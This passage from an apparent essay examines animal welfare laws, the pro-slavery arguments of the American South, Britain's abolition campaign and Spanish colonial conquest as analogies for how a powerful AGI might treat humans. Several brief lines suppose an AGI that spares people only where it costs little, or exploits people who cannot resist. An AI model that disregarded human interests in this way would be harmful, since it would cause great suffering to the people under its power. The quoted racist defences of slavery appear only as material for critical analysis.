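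Reformers such as the philosopher Peter Singer accept that animals deserve more than larger pens, but reply that billions of animals are suffering now and that few voters would support ending animal farming. The disagreement is partly factual, since it depends on whether reforms make people complacent or lead them to further reforms.

California's history supports the second answer, at least for similar reforms. Proposition 2 led to the egg sales law, and its vague wording led to Proposition 12. Self-interest played a part, because farmers who have to meet a standard want their competitors to meet it too. But self-interest can also slow reform. European farmers who bought enriched cages to comply with the 1999 directive now have a reason to resist replacing them, and the leaked draft would let some keep them until 2040.

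There is less evidence about the public. Glynn Tonsor and Nicole Olynk (2011) found in *Impacts of Animal Well-Being and Welfare Media on Meat Demand* that news coverage of animal welfare slightly reduced American demand for pork and poultry, and that consumers spent the money on food other than meat. This is evidence against the idea that welfare campaigns reassure meat eaters, although coverage of cruelty may affect people differently from news that a reform has passed.

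There is little sign that reform leads to abolition. Switzerland ended battery cages two decades before the EU did, yet in 2022 about 63% of Swiss voters rejected a proposal to phase out factory farming over 25 years. In 2024, six years after California passed Proposition 12, about 85% of voters in Sonoma County rejected a measure to close large animal farms there. These results don't prove that the earlier reforms made voters complacent, since both proposals might have lost by as much without the reforms.

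### What people will pay

Animal welfare laws met the least opposition where they affected little or no existing farming. Berkeley had no large animal farms when it voted to ban them, on the same day as the Sonoma vote. California also banned octopus farming that year, before anyone had started an octopus farm there. The Center for a Humane Economy lists eleven states as having ended the use of gestation crates. Most of them raise few pigs, with Ohio and Michigan the main exceptions, and the list does not include Iowa, which raises the most.

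Californians accepted higher pork prices for the sake of animals, but they shared the cost. A lone shopper who buys crate-free bacon pays the whole premium and changes almost nothing, whereas a voter knows that everyone else will pay too. This may be why people vote for standards that they don't choose in the supermarket. Laws can protect animals more than the market does when people care only weakly about them.

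Still, no law described here stops farmers from breeding and killing animals for food, and where voters were offered much stricter laws, they rejected them by wide margins. If a humanlike AGI cared about people roughly as much as they care about animals, it might spare them pointless cruelty and even give up a little to treat them better, but it would probably not give up anything it badly wanted.

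## Atlantic slavery and the arguments of its defenders

Unlike farm animals, enslaved people could tell their owners what they wanted, bargain a little, run away and sometimes revolt. Owners held them by force, but many also wanted to believe that owning people was right, and in the American South they set out their reasons at length in pamphlets and speeches. These are an unusually full record of how people with ordinary sympathies justified owning others.

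### The money at stake

SlaveVoyages, a database of slaving voyages, estimates that about 12.5 million captives left Africa for the Americas and about 10.7 million landed. Most of the others died at sea. Before 1820, according to Misevich, Domingues and colleagues (2017), four enslaved Africans crossed the Atlantic for every European. Traders took fewer than 400,000 captives directly to mainland North America, but the law there made the child of an enslaved mother a slave too. The enslaved population of the United States grew from almost 700,000 in 1790 to nearly 4 million in 1860.

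By 1860, enslaved people were the South's most important investment. The economic historians Williamson and Cain put their market value that year at about $3.06 billion, or 48% of all Southern wealth. The average price of one person had doubled since 1850, from about the price of a house to around $800. Owners earned 8 to 10% a year on average, according to Econlib, similar to the return on other American capital.

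Over 80% of free men in the South owned no slaves, while about 2,300 men each owned 100 or more. The richest Southerners stood to lose much of their fortune from abolition without compensation, whereas someone who gives up bacon loses very little.

### From necessary evil to positive good

Many slaveholding founders of the United States admitted that slavery was wrong. Thomas Jefferson, who enslaved more than 600 people over his lifetime, wrote that it taught masters to be tyrants. In 1820 he compared it to holding a wolf by the ear, because letting go seemed as dangerous as holding on. On this "necessary evil" view, an owner could condemn slavery without freeing anyone, since ending it would supposedly be worse.

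In January 1832, a few months after Nat Turner's slave revolt, Virginia's legislators debated abolition in public for two weeks. They judged it "inexpedient for the present", as Spannaus recounts, and instead passed harsher laws, including a ban on teaching Black people to read and write. Thomas Dew, a professor at the College of William & Mary, then published a long defence of slavery, which Southerners were still reprinting twenty years later.

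The Nat Turner Project's *Commentary on Debate* reproduces Dew's main arguments. He begins with the older view, conceding that slavery is contrary to the spirit of Christianity but arguing that nobody is guilty of keeping it if ending it would do more harm to both masters and slaves. He then praises slavery. He claims that masters become generous because they are used to looking after others, that their slaves love them, and that white men of every occupation treat one another as equals because Black people do the menial work. He also claims that the slave is the merriest being on earth and that liberty is "a something which he cannot comprehend". Finally, he reminds Virginians that slaves make up nearly a third of the state's wealth.

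The biblical argument for slavery probably reached more people than any other. Dew pointed out that the Israelites held slaves and that Jesus lived among Roman slaveholders without calling for abolition. Other writers added that Paul told servants to obey their masters and sent the runaway Onesimus back to his owner. Abolitionists replied with the Golden Rule and with a law in Deuteronomy against returning runaways. The defenders had a real case on the wording of particular verses, which is partly why their argument persuaded sincere Christians. But nothing in those verses limits slavery to Africans, and most defenders did not want to enslave white people. In the 1840s, American Methodists and Baptists split over slaveholding, largely between slave and free states.

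In February 1837, John C. Calhoun of South Carolina told the Senate that slavery was "a positive good". Teaching American History's *Speech on Abolition Petitions* contrasts this with the founders' view of slavery as an unavoidable evil. Abolitionists had been sending Congress petitions, and Calhoun warned that any concession would lead to further demands. He argued that in every wealthy society some people live on the labor of others, and that the South treated its laborers more humanely than Europe did. He said an old or sick slave had family nearby and a master's care, while a European pauper had the poorhouse. He also thought slavery saved the South from the conflict between labor and capital that troubled the North.

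James Henry Hammond, a planter who later represented the same state, made a blunter case in March 1858. In *The 'Mudsill' Theory*, an extract from a Senate speech, he said that every society needs a class to do its drudgery, one requiring only "a low order of intellect and but little skill". He compared this class to a mudsill, the lowest timber of a building's frame, because it supported everyone else. The South, he said, had found a race suited to the job by its vigor and docility. He told Northern senators that their own workers were slaves too, but hired by the day and left to fend for themselves.

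The Virginia writer George Fitzhugh took the attack on free labor furthest, in *Sociology for the South* (1854) and *Cannibals All!* (1857). He argued that competition forces free workers to accept whatever wage keeps them alive, and that their employers owe them nothing once they are old or ill, while a slaveowner has to feed his slaves for life. Fitzhugh concluded that slavery would suit many white workers as well. Few politicians in the South, a region of white farmers, were willing to repeat that claim.

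Fitzhugh and Calhoun were right that many free workers lived in misery. But they compared a well-run plantation with the worst of industrial Europe, and they did not ask enslaved people whether they preferred slavery to wage work. Thousands of people fled slavery for wage work in the North, and hardly anyone left wage work for slavery.

In 1851 Samuel Cartwright, a Louisiana doctor, proposed that slaves ran away because they suffered from a disease he called "drapetomania". To prevent it, he recommended feeding and housing slaves well while keeping them as submissive as children, and whipping those who became sulky without cause. He also invented a disease to explain careless work, and claimed that it dulled the skin so that sufferers barely felt punishment. Many people at the time found drapetomania ridiculous, but it gave those who claimed that slaves were happy a way to explain why some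 ran away.

The defenders' arguments were not very consistent. Owners called their slaves devoted, yet forbade them to read for fear they would learn about freedom. Dew argued in one pamphlet both that slavery was a burden nobody had chosen and that it was good for everyone. Motivated reasoning might well lead people to adopt arguments without checking them against each other. But inconsistency doesn't prove a motive, since political movements with much less to gain also collect conflicting arguments.

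### Kind masters

Dew compared the master to a father, whose authority over his children softens his heart. This is paternalism, the idea that owners looked after dependents who could not look after themselves. It let owners count food, clothing and shelter as gifts, and work as something slaves owed in return. But as Williamson and Cain point out, enslaved people produced much of their own food, clothing and housing.

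Paternalism also let an owner feel humane if he whipped people less than a notorious neighbor did. Dew admitted that some masters were cruel, but said that everyone around them shuddered at their cruelty and that their example strengthened benevolence. In Byrnes's terms, the owner's feeling came from Approval Reward, in a community that admired kind masters and did not require them to free anyone.

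There is some evidence on Calhoun's claim about the old and sick. Slaves who could no longer work had little market value, and sometimes a negative one because they cost more to keep than they produced. Williamson and Cain report ample evidence that such people got less food than the able-bodied, but no evidence that owners let them starve. The law forbade owners to abandon them, so it is hard to know how much of this care came from kindness.

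The record of sales is stronger evidence against the paternalist defense of slavery. Traders sold about 135,000 people in the New Orleans market alone between 1804 and 1862. OpenStax describes how the domestic trade expanded after Congress ended imports in 1808, and how it separated people from their kin. Owners who sold people when cotton prices rose were not treating them as most fathers treat their children. Hammond, who publicly praised the fidelity of slaves, sexually exploited two enslaved women, a mother and her daughter, according to the South Carolina Encyclopedia.

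Many owners nevertheless seem to have sincerely believed, on poor evidence, that their slaves were content. Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery in Maryland, wrote in his 1845 autobiography that slaves almost always told questioners that their masters were kind. He described a man who met his owner on the road, did not recognise him, and admitted that he was badly treated. A few weeks later the owner sold the man to a trader from Georgia. Because owners could punish honest answers, they mostly heard what they wanted to hear. An AGI that judged people's welfare by asking them could be misled in the same way if they had reason to fear its reaction.

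The Civil War removed some of that fear. Hundreds of thousands of people fled to the Union lines, and about 180,000 Black men joined the Union army, most of them from slave states. Dew had quoted with approval a senator who would arm his own slaves and trust them to defend him. Many owners wrote of their shock when the servants they trusted most walked away. Their shock shows that they had not known their slaves' devotion was an act. Of the failures of sympathy that Byrnes lists, this most closely matches the sincere belief that the sufferer is content.

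### Did opinion follow the money?

Self-interest can still shape sincere beliefs, and the timing gives some evidence that it did here. The positive-good defence spread while cotton was making slavery more profitable. But it also spread as abolitionists became louder and after Nat Turner's rebellion had frightened white Southerners, so timing alone can't show how much greed or fear contributed. The defence didn't closely follow slave prices either. When prices fell sharply in the depression that began in 1837, slavery's defenders did not soften their claims.

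Comparisons between places are more informative. The best known, *The Political Legacy of American Slavery* (Acharya, Blackwell and Sen, 2016), used surveys of more than 40,000 white Southerners. In counties where the enslaved share of the population in 1860 was 20 percentage points higher, white people's support for affirmative action today is about 3 points lower. White people in these counties also express more racial resentment and colder feelings toward Black people.

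The link might exist because unusually hostile people had settled in slaveholding areas to begin with. To address this, Acharya and colleagues used differences in how well land suited cotton, which depended on soil and climate and affected where slavery spread, but had little to do with settlers' opinions. Estimated this way, the link was stronger, at about 5 points instead of 3. Outside the South, where land suited to cotton had no slaves on it, the same comparison gave a very small difference or one in the opposite direction.

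These surveys measure opinion 150 years after slavery ended, so they are only indirect evidence about why people defended it. Acharya and colleagues attribute the link between slavery and present-day attitudes mainly to what happened after 1865. Landowners who had lost their slaves still needed cheap Black labor, which gave them a reason to encourage racial hostility, and parents passed that hostility on to their children. This explanation is supported by the link being weaker today in places that adopted tractors early and so needed fewer farm workers. In their later book, *Deep Roots*, they argue that before the Civil War, white opinion on race did not vary with how much slavery there was nearby.

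That claim would count against the idea that interest shaped the antebellum defence, but the political scientists David Bateman and Eric Schickler think it is wrong. Broadstreet's *Deeper Roots*, a blog post on their research, describes how state legislators in Virginia, North Carolina and Tennessee voted before the war. In Virginia, members from areas with more slaves were less willing to consider a plan of abolition and more willing to stop free Black people from learning to read. They took the harsher side in five of the six votes examined. The exception was a bill to remove free Black people from the state, which had been amended to make leaving voluntary. Some slaveowners opposed the amended bill because they thought it would lead to emancipation, so this vote also fits their interests.

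However, a legislator may vote for slavery to please planters without believing Dew's arguments. The votes also don't show whether owning slaves changed people's minds or whether people who already approved of slavery bought slaves. *Wealth, Slaveownership, and Fighting for the Confederacy* (Hall, Huff and Kuriwaki, 2019) addresses the second problem by using a lottery that Georgia held in 1832 for land it had taken from the Cherokee. Luck decided who won, so winners and losers should have held similar opinions beforehand.

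No list of the losers survives, so Hall and colleagues searched the 1850 census for men who would have been eligible and compared the households of winners with those of the rest.

| | Winners | Probable losers |
|---|---|---|
| Households | 1,975 | 11,439 |
| Owned at least one slave in 1850 | 40.6% | 37.4% |

The lottery winners' households also sent more men to the Confederate army about thirty years later. Fighting is a rough measure of conviction, because men also joined under pressure from neighbors or the draft. The researchers also had to identify soldiers by matching names, which can misidentify people. Still, this is the best evidence that wealth came before commitment to slavery, because winning the lottery did not depend on a person's views about slavery.

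The racist ideology used to defend slavery survived the Civil War. *The Unintended Consequences of Emancipation* tracks the phrase "white supremacy" in Southern newspapers from 1800 to 1920. Its use rose after abolition, especially where slavery had been most concentrated. The phrase is a crude measure of the ideology, since editors had little need to call for white supremacy while the law guaranteed it. Still, the pattern resembles the 1830s, when slaveholders defended slavery more loudly once it came under threat.

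### Supporters who owned nobody

Financial interest in slavery explains less about the white majority, who owned no slaves. Hall and colleagues estimate that 410,646 households without slaves supplied Confederate soldiers, more than twice the total number of slaveowning households. These households were less likely than slaveowning ones to supply soldiers, but most of the army came from them.

Some white people who owned no slaves hoped to buy them one day. Others worked for planters or sold to them, and many feared what freed people might do. Dew's point about equality probably mattered too. In a society where color was "the true mark of aristocracy", as Dew put it, a poor white farmer had a rank that abolition would take away. W. E. B. Du Bois later called this a "psychological wage" for white workers. It was a kind of self-interest, though not a financial one, and it depended on having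 someone to look down on.

Support was far from universal. In northwest Georgia so many men dodged the draft that the army came to round them up, and the western counties of Virginia, where few people owned slaves, broke away to form a new state. One North Carolina woman asked the governor to send her husband home because he had "nothing to fight for". Resistance was strongest in areas with little slavery, which partly supports the economic reading.

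Owners who freed people are stronger evidence against that reading. In 1782 Virginia made it easier to free slaves, and in 1791 the planter Robert Carter began freeing about 500 people, against the wishes of many neighbors. Edward Coles inherited slaves in Virginia, took them west in 1819, freed them and gave each family 160 acres. Jefferson had advised him not to free them. Both men gave up a fortune on principle, with no obvious gain to themselves.

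Owners who freed people out of sympathy or principle are hard to count, because freeing someone could also be profitable. *Manumission in Nineteenth Century Virginia* found that owners freed the more productive people at younger ages. Those people had better prospects outside slavery, so they worked harder to buy their freedom, and the owner gained both the extra work and the purchase price. Other owners freed people only in their wills, which passed the cost to their heirs. States also made freeing people harder over time, and from 1806 Virginia required newly freed people to leave the state within a year. Some owners did give up a very large financial interest out of sympathy or principle, but this was rare. The 1860 census recorded roughly 3,000 people freed in the previous year, fewer than one in a thousand of those enslaved.

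### Relying on minds they discounted

Slaveowners could not play down their victims' minds as easily as meat eaters can, because they made their money from human abilities. According to Williamson and Cain, buyers paid 55% more for a blacksmith than for an otherwise similar man, 45% more for a carpenter and 20% more for a cook. Buyers paid 60% less for someone known to have run away, so they took into account the will to be free, which Dew had called incomprehensible.

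Plantation discipline also depended on human feeling. Threats of whipping or sale worked because enslaved people could foresee the harm and loved the relatives they might lose. Some owners let slaves hire themselves out and keep part of their wages, which made sense only if the slaves could plan and save. Hammond wanted laborers to have docility and "fidelity", a moral quality that people don't expect of tools.

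Defenders of slavery therefore selectively acknowledged the capacities that made enslaved people useful, and denied or gave little weight to those that would have given them a claim to freedom. They usually conceded that enslaved people could suffer and be happy, but insisted that they were happy. This is closer to the response of pork eaters who accepted that pigs are clever but gave them little more moral weight for it.

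In January 1865, as the Confederacy ran out of soldiers, some of its leaders proposed arming slaves. Howell Cobb, a Georgia general and planter, objected that "if slaves will make good soldiers our whole theory of slavery is wrong". Two months later the Confederate Congress voted to enlist slaves anyway, without promising them freedom.

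## The British campaign against the slave trade and slavery

In the 1780s British ships carried more enslaved Africans across the Atlantic than those of any other country. By 1838 Britain had banned the trade, freed about 800,000 people in its colonies and sent warships after other nations' slave traders. Most of the Britons who campaigned for this had never met an enslaved person and could expect nothing in return from the people they were trying to free. No other historical case is better evidence that a powerful group will give up something valuable for a weak one, so it matters how much Britain gave up and why.

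### From a Quaker petition to emancipation

By the 1770s many Britons thought slavery was wrong, but almost nobody campaigned against it. The Quakers, a small Protestant group opposed to war, organised first, though some of them had owned slaves themselves. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview about his research, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown explains that purists in the group made giving up slaves a test of being a true Quaker, and that Quakers took the cause to the public only around the time of the American Revolution.

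Quakers petitioned Parliament against the slave trade in 1783, and in 1787 nine Quakers and three Anglicans formed a committee in London to oppose it. One of the Anglicans, Thomas Clarkson, travelled the country collecting evidence, and the MP William Wilberforce led the cause in Parliament. The committee campaigned against the trade rather than slavery itself because it expected slavery to die out once planters could no longer buy new captives.

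The campaigners made the public think about the slave trade, which it had preferred to ignore. They circulated a diagram of the slave ship *Brookes* with 454 people packed into its hold, and supporters wore medallions of a kneeling slave. Clarkson estimated that about 300,000 people gave up West Indian sugar. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999) reports that petitions in 1791 and 1792 drew about 390,000 signatures, equal to nearly a fifth of Britain's adult men.

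In 1792 the House of Commons voted to end the trade, but the House of Lords shelved the bill. The French Revolution then made British conservatives afraid of any reform, and abolition looked especially suspect after revolutionary France freed the slaves in its colonies. The trade kept growing. Royal Museums Greenwich counts around 1,340 British slaving voyages between 1791 and 1800, which carried nearly 400,000 Africans to the Americas. Parliament banned part of the trade in 1806 and the rest in 1807.

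Slavery did not wither, and planters did not treat enslaved people any better. In 1823 abolitionists began a second campaign, and the government responded with a policy of "amelioration", which asked the colonies to stop the flogging of women, limit the separation of families and let enslaved people testify in court. Most colonial assemblies refused or stalled. Murphy's *Experiencing Abolition at the Edges of Empire* (2026) reports that plantation slavery intensified during these years in St Lucia and Trinidad, which London governed directly. But unlike hens under cage rules, enslaved people could use the reforms themselves. *Improper and Almost Rebellious Conduct*, an article in the *American Historical Review*, describes how they took complaints of abuse to magistrates.

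By 1830 the movement had given up on improving conditions under slavery and wanted full emancipation. Just after Christmas 1831, tens of thousands of enslaved people in Jamaica rebelled. Planters' militias killed hundreds and burned Baptist and Methodist churches. A year later, in the first election after Parliament widened the right to vote, between 140 and 200 candidates who had pledged to support emancipation won seats. In May 1833 campaigners delivered petitions with nearly 1.5 million signatures, almost twice the number of voters in Britain.

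Parliament passed the Slavery Abolition Act that summer, but most enslaved people were not freed when it took effect in August 1834. Those over the age of six had to work for their former owners as "apprentices", mostly without pay, until 1840 at the latest. The government paid the owners £20 million in compensation and paid the enslaved people nothing. The £20 million was about 5% of GDP, according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), and the government did not finish repaying the debt it took on for this until 2015. Many abolitionists objected to compensating the owners because nobody could rightfully own a person, but Parliament was full of property owners who feared the precedent of taking property without compensation. Apprenticeship ended early, in 1838, after another wave of petitions.

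### Did slavery still pay?

In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the Trinidadian historian Eric Williams argued that Britain abolished slavery because the country no longer needed it. In his account, the sugar colonies were in decline, British wealth increasingly came from industry, and the abolitionists' moral language hid economic motives. If he was right, Britain gave up very little by ending slavery.

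In *Econocide*, Drescher (1977) replied that British slavery was at the height of its potential in 1807, and that public pressure forced the government to act against the country's economic interests. The trade figures support this. British ships carried 52% of the captives who crossed the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies produced 55% of the world's sugar in 1805–06, and both shares were rising. In the 35 years after the ban, sugar output fell by nearly a quarter in the British West Indies while more than tripling in competing slave economies. A reviewer in *The New York Review of Books* concluded that Drescher had undercut a vital part of Williams's thesis but could have distinguished more clearly between the colonies' profits and their unhealthy dependence on sugar.

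Economic interest still helps explain who wanted abolition. Figueroa and Fouka (2023), in *Structural Transformation and Value Change*, use data on anti-slavery petitions to argue that industrialisation gave more power to groups with little economic stake in slavery. These groups didn't need to profit from abolition to support it, as long as it cost them less than it cost the planters.

Some MPs may also have wanted a selfish reason for doing the right thing. Santin (2014) analysed parliamentary speeches and found that the ban passed once abolitionists used more economic arguments. They defended the partial ban of 1806 as a way to avoid building up captured islands that France would probably get back. When a peer accused the prime minister, Lord Grenville, of using this argument as a disguise for abolition, Grenville replied that if so he would be glad, "not of the disguise, but of the abolition".

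### What it cost

Kaufmann and Pape call Britain's campaign the most expensive international moral action in modern history. They estimate that Britain lost about 5,000 lives, mostly to disease, and an average of 1.78% of its national income a year from 1808 to 1867. The income figure combines their estimates of eight kinds of loss. By comparison, Norway, the most generous donor of foreign aid, gave about 1% of its national income a year between 1975 and 1996.

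| Loss | Share of national income per year |
|---|---|
| Naval, diplomatic and legal costs of suppressing the trade | 0.05% |
| Compensation to slaveowners | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Lost slave trade, including goods supplied to traders | 0.55% |
| Lower exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Lower exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Lost business shipping sugar | 0.23% |
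| Higher sugar prices in Britain | 0.24% |

These figures add up to 1.95%, not 1.78%. The difference equals the line for exports to West Africa, so Kaufmann and Pape may have left it out of the total to avoid counting the same goods twice. They don't show the calculations behind the eight estimates.

About three-quarters of the total is business that Britain would supposedly have done if it had kept trading and using slaves. Nobody can measure that directly, because it depends on how British traders and planters would have fared over the next sixty years. The government's spending on suppression and compensation came to only 0.14%. Alan Lester, a historian of the British Empire, criticises campaigners for a naval memorial who present the whole figure as the cost of the Royal Navy's patrols, which were only part of the 0.05%. Lester also cites the historian David Eltis's calculation that Britain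 spent almost as much on suppressing the trade between 1816 and 1862 as it had earned in profits over the same number of years before 1807. But those profits had been a larger share of a smaller economy, and Britons had been trading slaves for much longer than the period Eltis compared.

Giving up the profits of a crime isn't generosity, and Lester is right that the figure doesn't show that Britain made amends for the slave trade. Lost profits are still relevant to how a powerful AGI might behave, because an AGI that spared people would also be giving up something it could have taken. By that measure, Britain's sacrifice was large even if the true figure was half of Kaufmann and Pape's estimate.

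The sacrifice had limits. The abolitionists themselves mostly paid through higher taxes and more expensive sugar. From 1835 to 1846, import duties that favored sugar from Britain's colonies, where slavery had ended, cost British consumers at least £5 million a year. Parliament then voted to equalize the duties, and cheaper slave-grown sugar came in from Brazil and Cuba. Partly as a result, slave exports from West Africa rose to more than 78,000 people a year, close to the peak of the 1780s. British mills also kept buying most of their cotton from the American South.

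### From disapproval to action

Brown thinks the main puzzle is why disapproval of slavery turned into action. Most people who learned about the slave trade were horrified but did nothing, and Brown compares them with people today who know that meat production is cruel and eat meat anyway. *Moral Capital* (2006) traces the change to the American Revolution. American patriots blamed British merchants for the slave trade, the British blamed American planters, and slavery became part of an argument about which side deserved to govern. After losing the war, Britons could recover some moral standing by attacking the trade. Brown claims only that the war made a movement possible, not that it caused the movement.

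In Brown's view, nearly every abolitionist had another purpose that mattered at least as much to them. Clarkson, who was in his twenties when the campaign began, saw it as a way to make his name. In Byrnes's terms, this was Approval Reward, which helped the enslaved as the campaigners changed what people in Britain admired.

Kaufmann and Pape emphasise religion. Most of the movement's support came from Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England such as Methodists, Baptists and Quakers. They saw slavery as part of a corrupt system that also included the aristocracy and the official church, which discriminated against them. Many also believed that God would punish the whole nation for its sins. Kaufmann and Pape conclude that people rarely make large sacrifices purely to benefit foreigners, and that the Dissenters did so because they believed they were saving England.

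This explanation may underrate the Dissenters' sympathy. The fear of punishment made sense only to people who already believed that slavery was a terrible wrong. Also, not every supporter appealed to God's anger. In 1789, 769 cutlers from Sheffield petitioned Parliament to end the trade because it was inhumane, even though they expected to lose sales to Africa.

Conviction also mattered later, when the costs were well known. The economists Gwee and Tan, whose research Marginal Revolution summarises, studied parliamentary votes on whether to withdraw the naval patrols and found that ideology was the main reason MPs voted to keep them. The patrols freed about 150,000 people and at their peak used over 14% of the Royal Navy's fleet, but they reduced the trade only modestly. Electoral pressure also helped the antislavery side. Dissenters made up about 21% of voters after 1832, and elections were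 close, so few governments wanted to offend them.

### Pressure from the enslaved

Enslaved people also fought for their freedom. Those in the French colony of Saint-Domingue rebelled in 1791, and the victors founded Haiti in 1804. Hazareesingh (2025), in *Rebellion and Resistance of the Enslaved in the Atlantic World*, argues that rebels there and elsewhere spurred on the abolition movement in Britain, France and the United States. History Reclaimed, a group of historians who campaign against what they see as unfair attacks on Britain's past, point out that the number and price of captives kept rising after the revolt in Saint-Domingue began. Fear of revolt therefore can't by itself explain Britain's 1807 ban on the slave trade.

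The Jamaican revolt probably had more influence, because Parliament voted for emancipation only a year and a half later. The planters' attacks on churches and missionaries outraged Dissenters in Britain. The revolt may also have changed slaveowners' minds. *Slave Revolts and the Abolition of Slavery in the British Empire* (Leon-Ablan, 2024) compares constituencies in England and Wales and finds that MPs were more likely to vote for abolition if more of their residents owned slaves in colonies that had seen revolts. This is surprising, since one would expect slaveowners to push their MPs to vote against it. Leon-Ablan's explanation is that revolts lowered the value of slaves, which gave their owners more reason to accept compensation. If this is right, some of the support for emancipation came from slaveowners acting in their own financial interest.

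Revolt didn't always help. Nat Turner's rebellion came only four months before the Jamaican one, but it led to harsher laws in Virginia, where slaveowners had great influence over the legislature. In Britain, by contrast, only 12 to 19 MPs firmly supported the West India Interest, the planters' and merchants' lobby, in 1833, by Kaufmann and Pape's count. The lobby may have been stronger than that count suggests. The historian Michael Taylor, quoted in International Socialism's *Capitalism and Slavery revisited*, thinks it "was the establishment", since its allies included the royal family and leading politicians. But most of those allies did not depend on slavery for their income.

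People in Britain were free to publish, petition and question candidates about slavery, while Southern US states banned abolitionist writing and many postmasters there refused to deliver it. Britain ended slavery through open argument among people who mostly owned no slaves, together with resistance by enslaved people. Argument and resistance would be little help against an AGI if every system with real power stood to gain from mistreating people, or if people had no means of resisting.

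### How far the moral circle widened

People who believe that moral circles tend to widen over time (moral circle expansion) often cite abolition as their best example, and it supports them to some extent. Hundreds of thousands of people campaigned for half a century on behalf of strangers of another race thousands of miles away.

But most Britons already accepted that Africans were human beings with interests. The main change was in how much they were prepared to do about it. They did not come to see Africans as equals. Brown says that almost all abolitionists believed in some form of racial inferiority, expected freed people to go on working for others, and did not ask enslaved people what they wanted. Slavery also remained legal in British India until 1843.

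Forced labor also continued in other forms. Lester describes how officials forced at least 8,000 of the people the navy found on slave ships into the army and navy, and bound others to unpaid work for up to 14 years. Officials later shipped about 15,000 to the West Indies to replace workers who had left the plantations.

Planters also turned to indentured workers. From the 1830s until the First World War, recruiters sent more than a million Indians to Mauritius, the Caribbean and other colonies, usually on five-year contracts. Some recruiters lied about the work, and colonial courts could jail workers who left it. Indenture still differed from slavery because employers had to pay wages, contracts ended, and workers' children were born free.

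Forced labor is now illegal almost everywhere but still common. The International Labour Organization and its partners estimated that 27.6 million people were in forced labor on any given day in 2021, or about 3.5 in every thousand. That is more than twice the number of captives who left Africa during the whole Atlantic slave trade, though the world's population is now far larger. Abolition ended legal slavery and greatly reduced the share of people in bondage, but people still exploit others where the law is weak or the victims are out of sight.

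### Whether slavery could have lasted

The philosopher William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), argues that abolition was contingent, meaning it could easily not have happened. He draws on Brown, who thinks slavery could have survived well into the 20th century, even in industrial economies. Brown also claims that no country abolished slavery without British example or force. This is overstated, since Haiti's rebels freed themselves, and Vermont and Pennsylvania had passed laws against slavery before the London committee existed.

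Animal Charity Evaluators, a group that studies social movements for lessons about helping animals, agrees that Parliament would not have banned the trade in 1807 without an organised movement. But it argues that the movement would probably have succeeded over a similar period even if sugar had been more valuable to Britain. This is plausible for the British trade ban, which nearly passed in 1792. It is much less certain for the rest of the world, where several governments acted only under British pressure. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* (2012) warns against giving Britain all the credit even in such cases. Brazil had banned the trade in 1831, but the ban had little effect until 1850, when British warships entered Brazilian harbours and Brazil's own government became willing and able to enforce it.

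Progress could also go backwards. France freed the slaves in its colonies in 1794. In 1802 Napoleon made slavery legal again, and French troops in Guadeloupe forced people who had been free for eight years back to the plantations. They and their children remained enslaved until 1848.

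## Colonial conquest

British abolitionists beat the planters partly because few MPs depended on slavery for their income. Nearly three centuries earlier, the Spanish crown tried to protect the people of its American colonies from its settlers, who were armed and lived an ocean away. The crown mostly failed, and it profited from that failure. In other colonies, settlers wanted land and had little use for the people living on it, which put those people in a different kind of danger.

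### The Requerimiento and the encomienda

From 1513, Spanish captains had orders to read out a legal notice, the Requerimiento, before attacking Indigenous people. Teaching Legal History's *El Requerimiento (1513)* gives the text. The speaker says that God put St Peter in charge of the world, that a later pope gave these lands to the Spanish monarchs, and that listeners must accept the monarchs' rule. The speaker promises that those who agree may keep their families, land and freedom, and will not be forced to convert to Christianity. The speaker threatens those who refuse with war and slavery, and tells them that any deaths "are your fault".

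According to World History Encyclopedia's *Spanish Requirement*, captains often had the notice read only in Spanish, and sometimes from beyond the range of missiles. The speaker ends by asking a notary to certify the reading, so it was probably meant mainly for an audience in Spain. Like the slaveowners of the American South, the conquerors credited their victims with minds when it suited them. They treated the listeners as capable of weighing a legal argument so that they could blame them for rejecting it.

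After a conquest, the Spanish crown assigned groups of Indigenous people to individual settlers under a system called the encomienda. The settler, or encomendero, could demand labor or tribute from them and owed them protection and Christian teaching in return. Yeager (1995) explains in *Encomienda or Slavery?* that this differed from slavery because the crown limited encomenderos' rights to trade these people, move them or leave them to heirs. Yeager argues that the crown gave up revenue by choosing this system because it wanted to secure its rule and was biased against slavery.

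Those restrictions may have made the treatment worse. A Southern slaveowner who worked someone to death in 1860 lost about $800, whereas an encomendero could not sell his workers and so lost no resale value when one died. Livi Bacci (2003), in *Las múltiples causas de la catástrofe*, reports that settlers who feared losing their workers in the next redistribution drove them harder. According to Batchelder and Sanchez (2012), in *The encomienda and the optimizing imperialist*, Spanish authorities knew that the encomienda was helping to destroy the population, yet the crown kept introducing the most destructive form of it.

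### Disease, violence and forced labor

Koch, Brierley and colleagues (2019), in *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying*, combined 119 regional estimates and concluded that about 60 million people lived in the Americas in 1492. A century later about 6 million were left. The 1492 figure is very uncertain, and other scholars' estimates range from 8 million to 113 million.

Koch and colleagues attribute the loss to European epidemics, the usual explanation. Smallpox, measles and other diseases reached people who had no immunity to them. But smallpox alone could hardly have killed so many. Livi Bacci imagines an epidemic that infects everyone, kills half of them, and returns every ten years to infect those born since. After 50 years and six epidemics, about 200 of every 1,000 people would remain, or about 415 if the disease killed 30% of those infected.

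The best evidence that something else was killing people comes from Hispaniola, the island now divided between Haiti and the Dominican Republic. Livi Bacci traces the decline of its people, the Taíno.

| Date | Taíno on Hispaniola |
|---|---|
| 1492 | Most likely 200,000–300,000 |
| 1508 | 60,000 |
| 1510 | Under 34,000 |
| 1514 | About 26,000 |
| After the smallpox of 1518–19 | A few thousand |
| 1548 | Perhaps under 500 |

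The population had fallen by about nine-tenths before the first recorded epidemic. An earlier epidemic could have gone unrecorded, but friars, officials and settlers wrote a good deal about the island in those years and none mentioned one. Las Casas and the historian Oviedo, who disagreed about most things, both blamed the hunt for gold and the encomienda for the decline.

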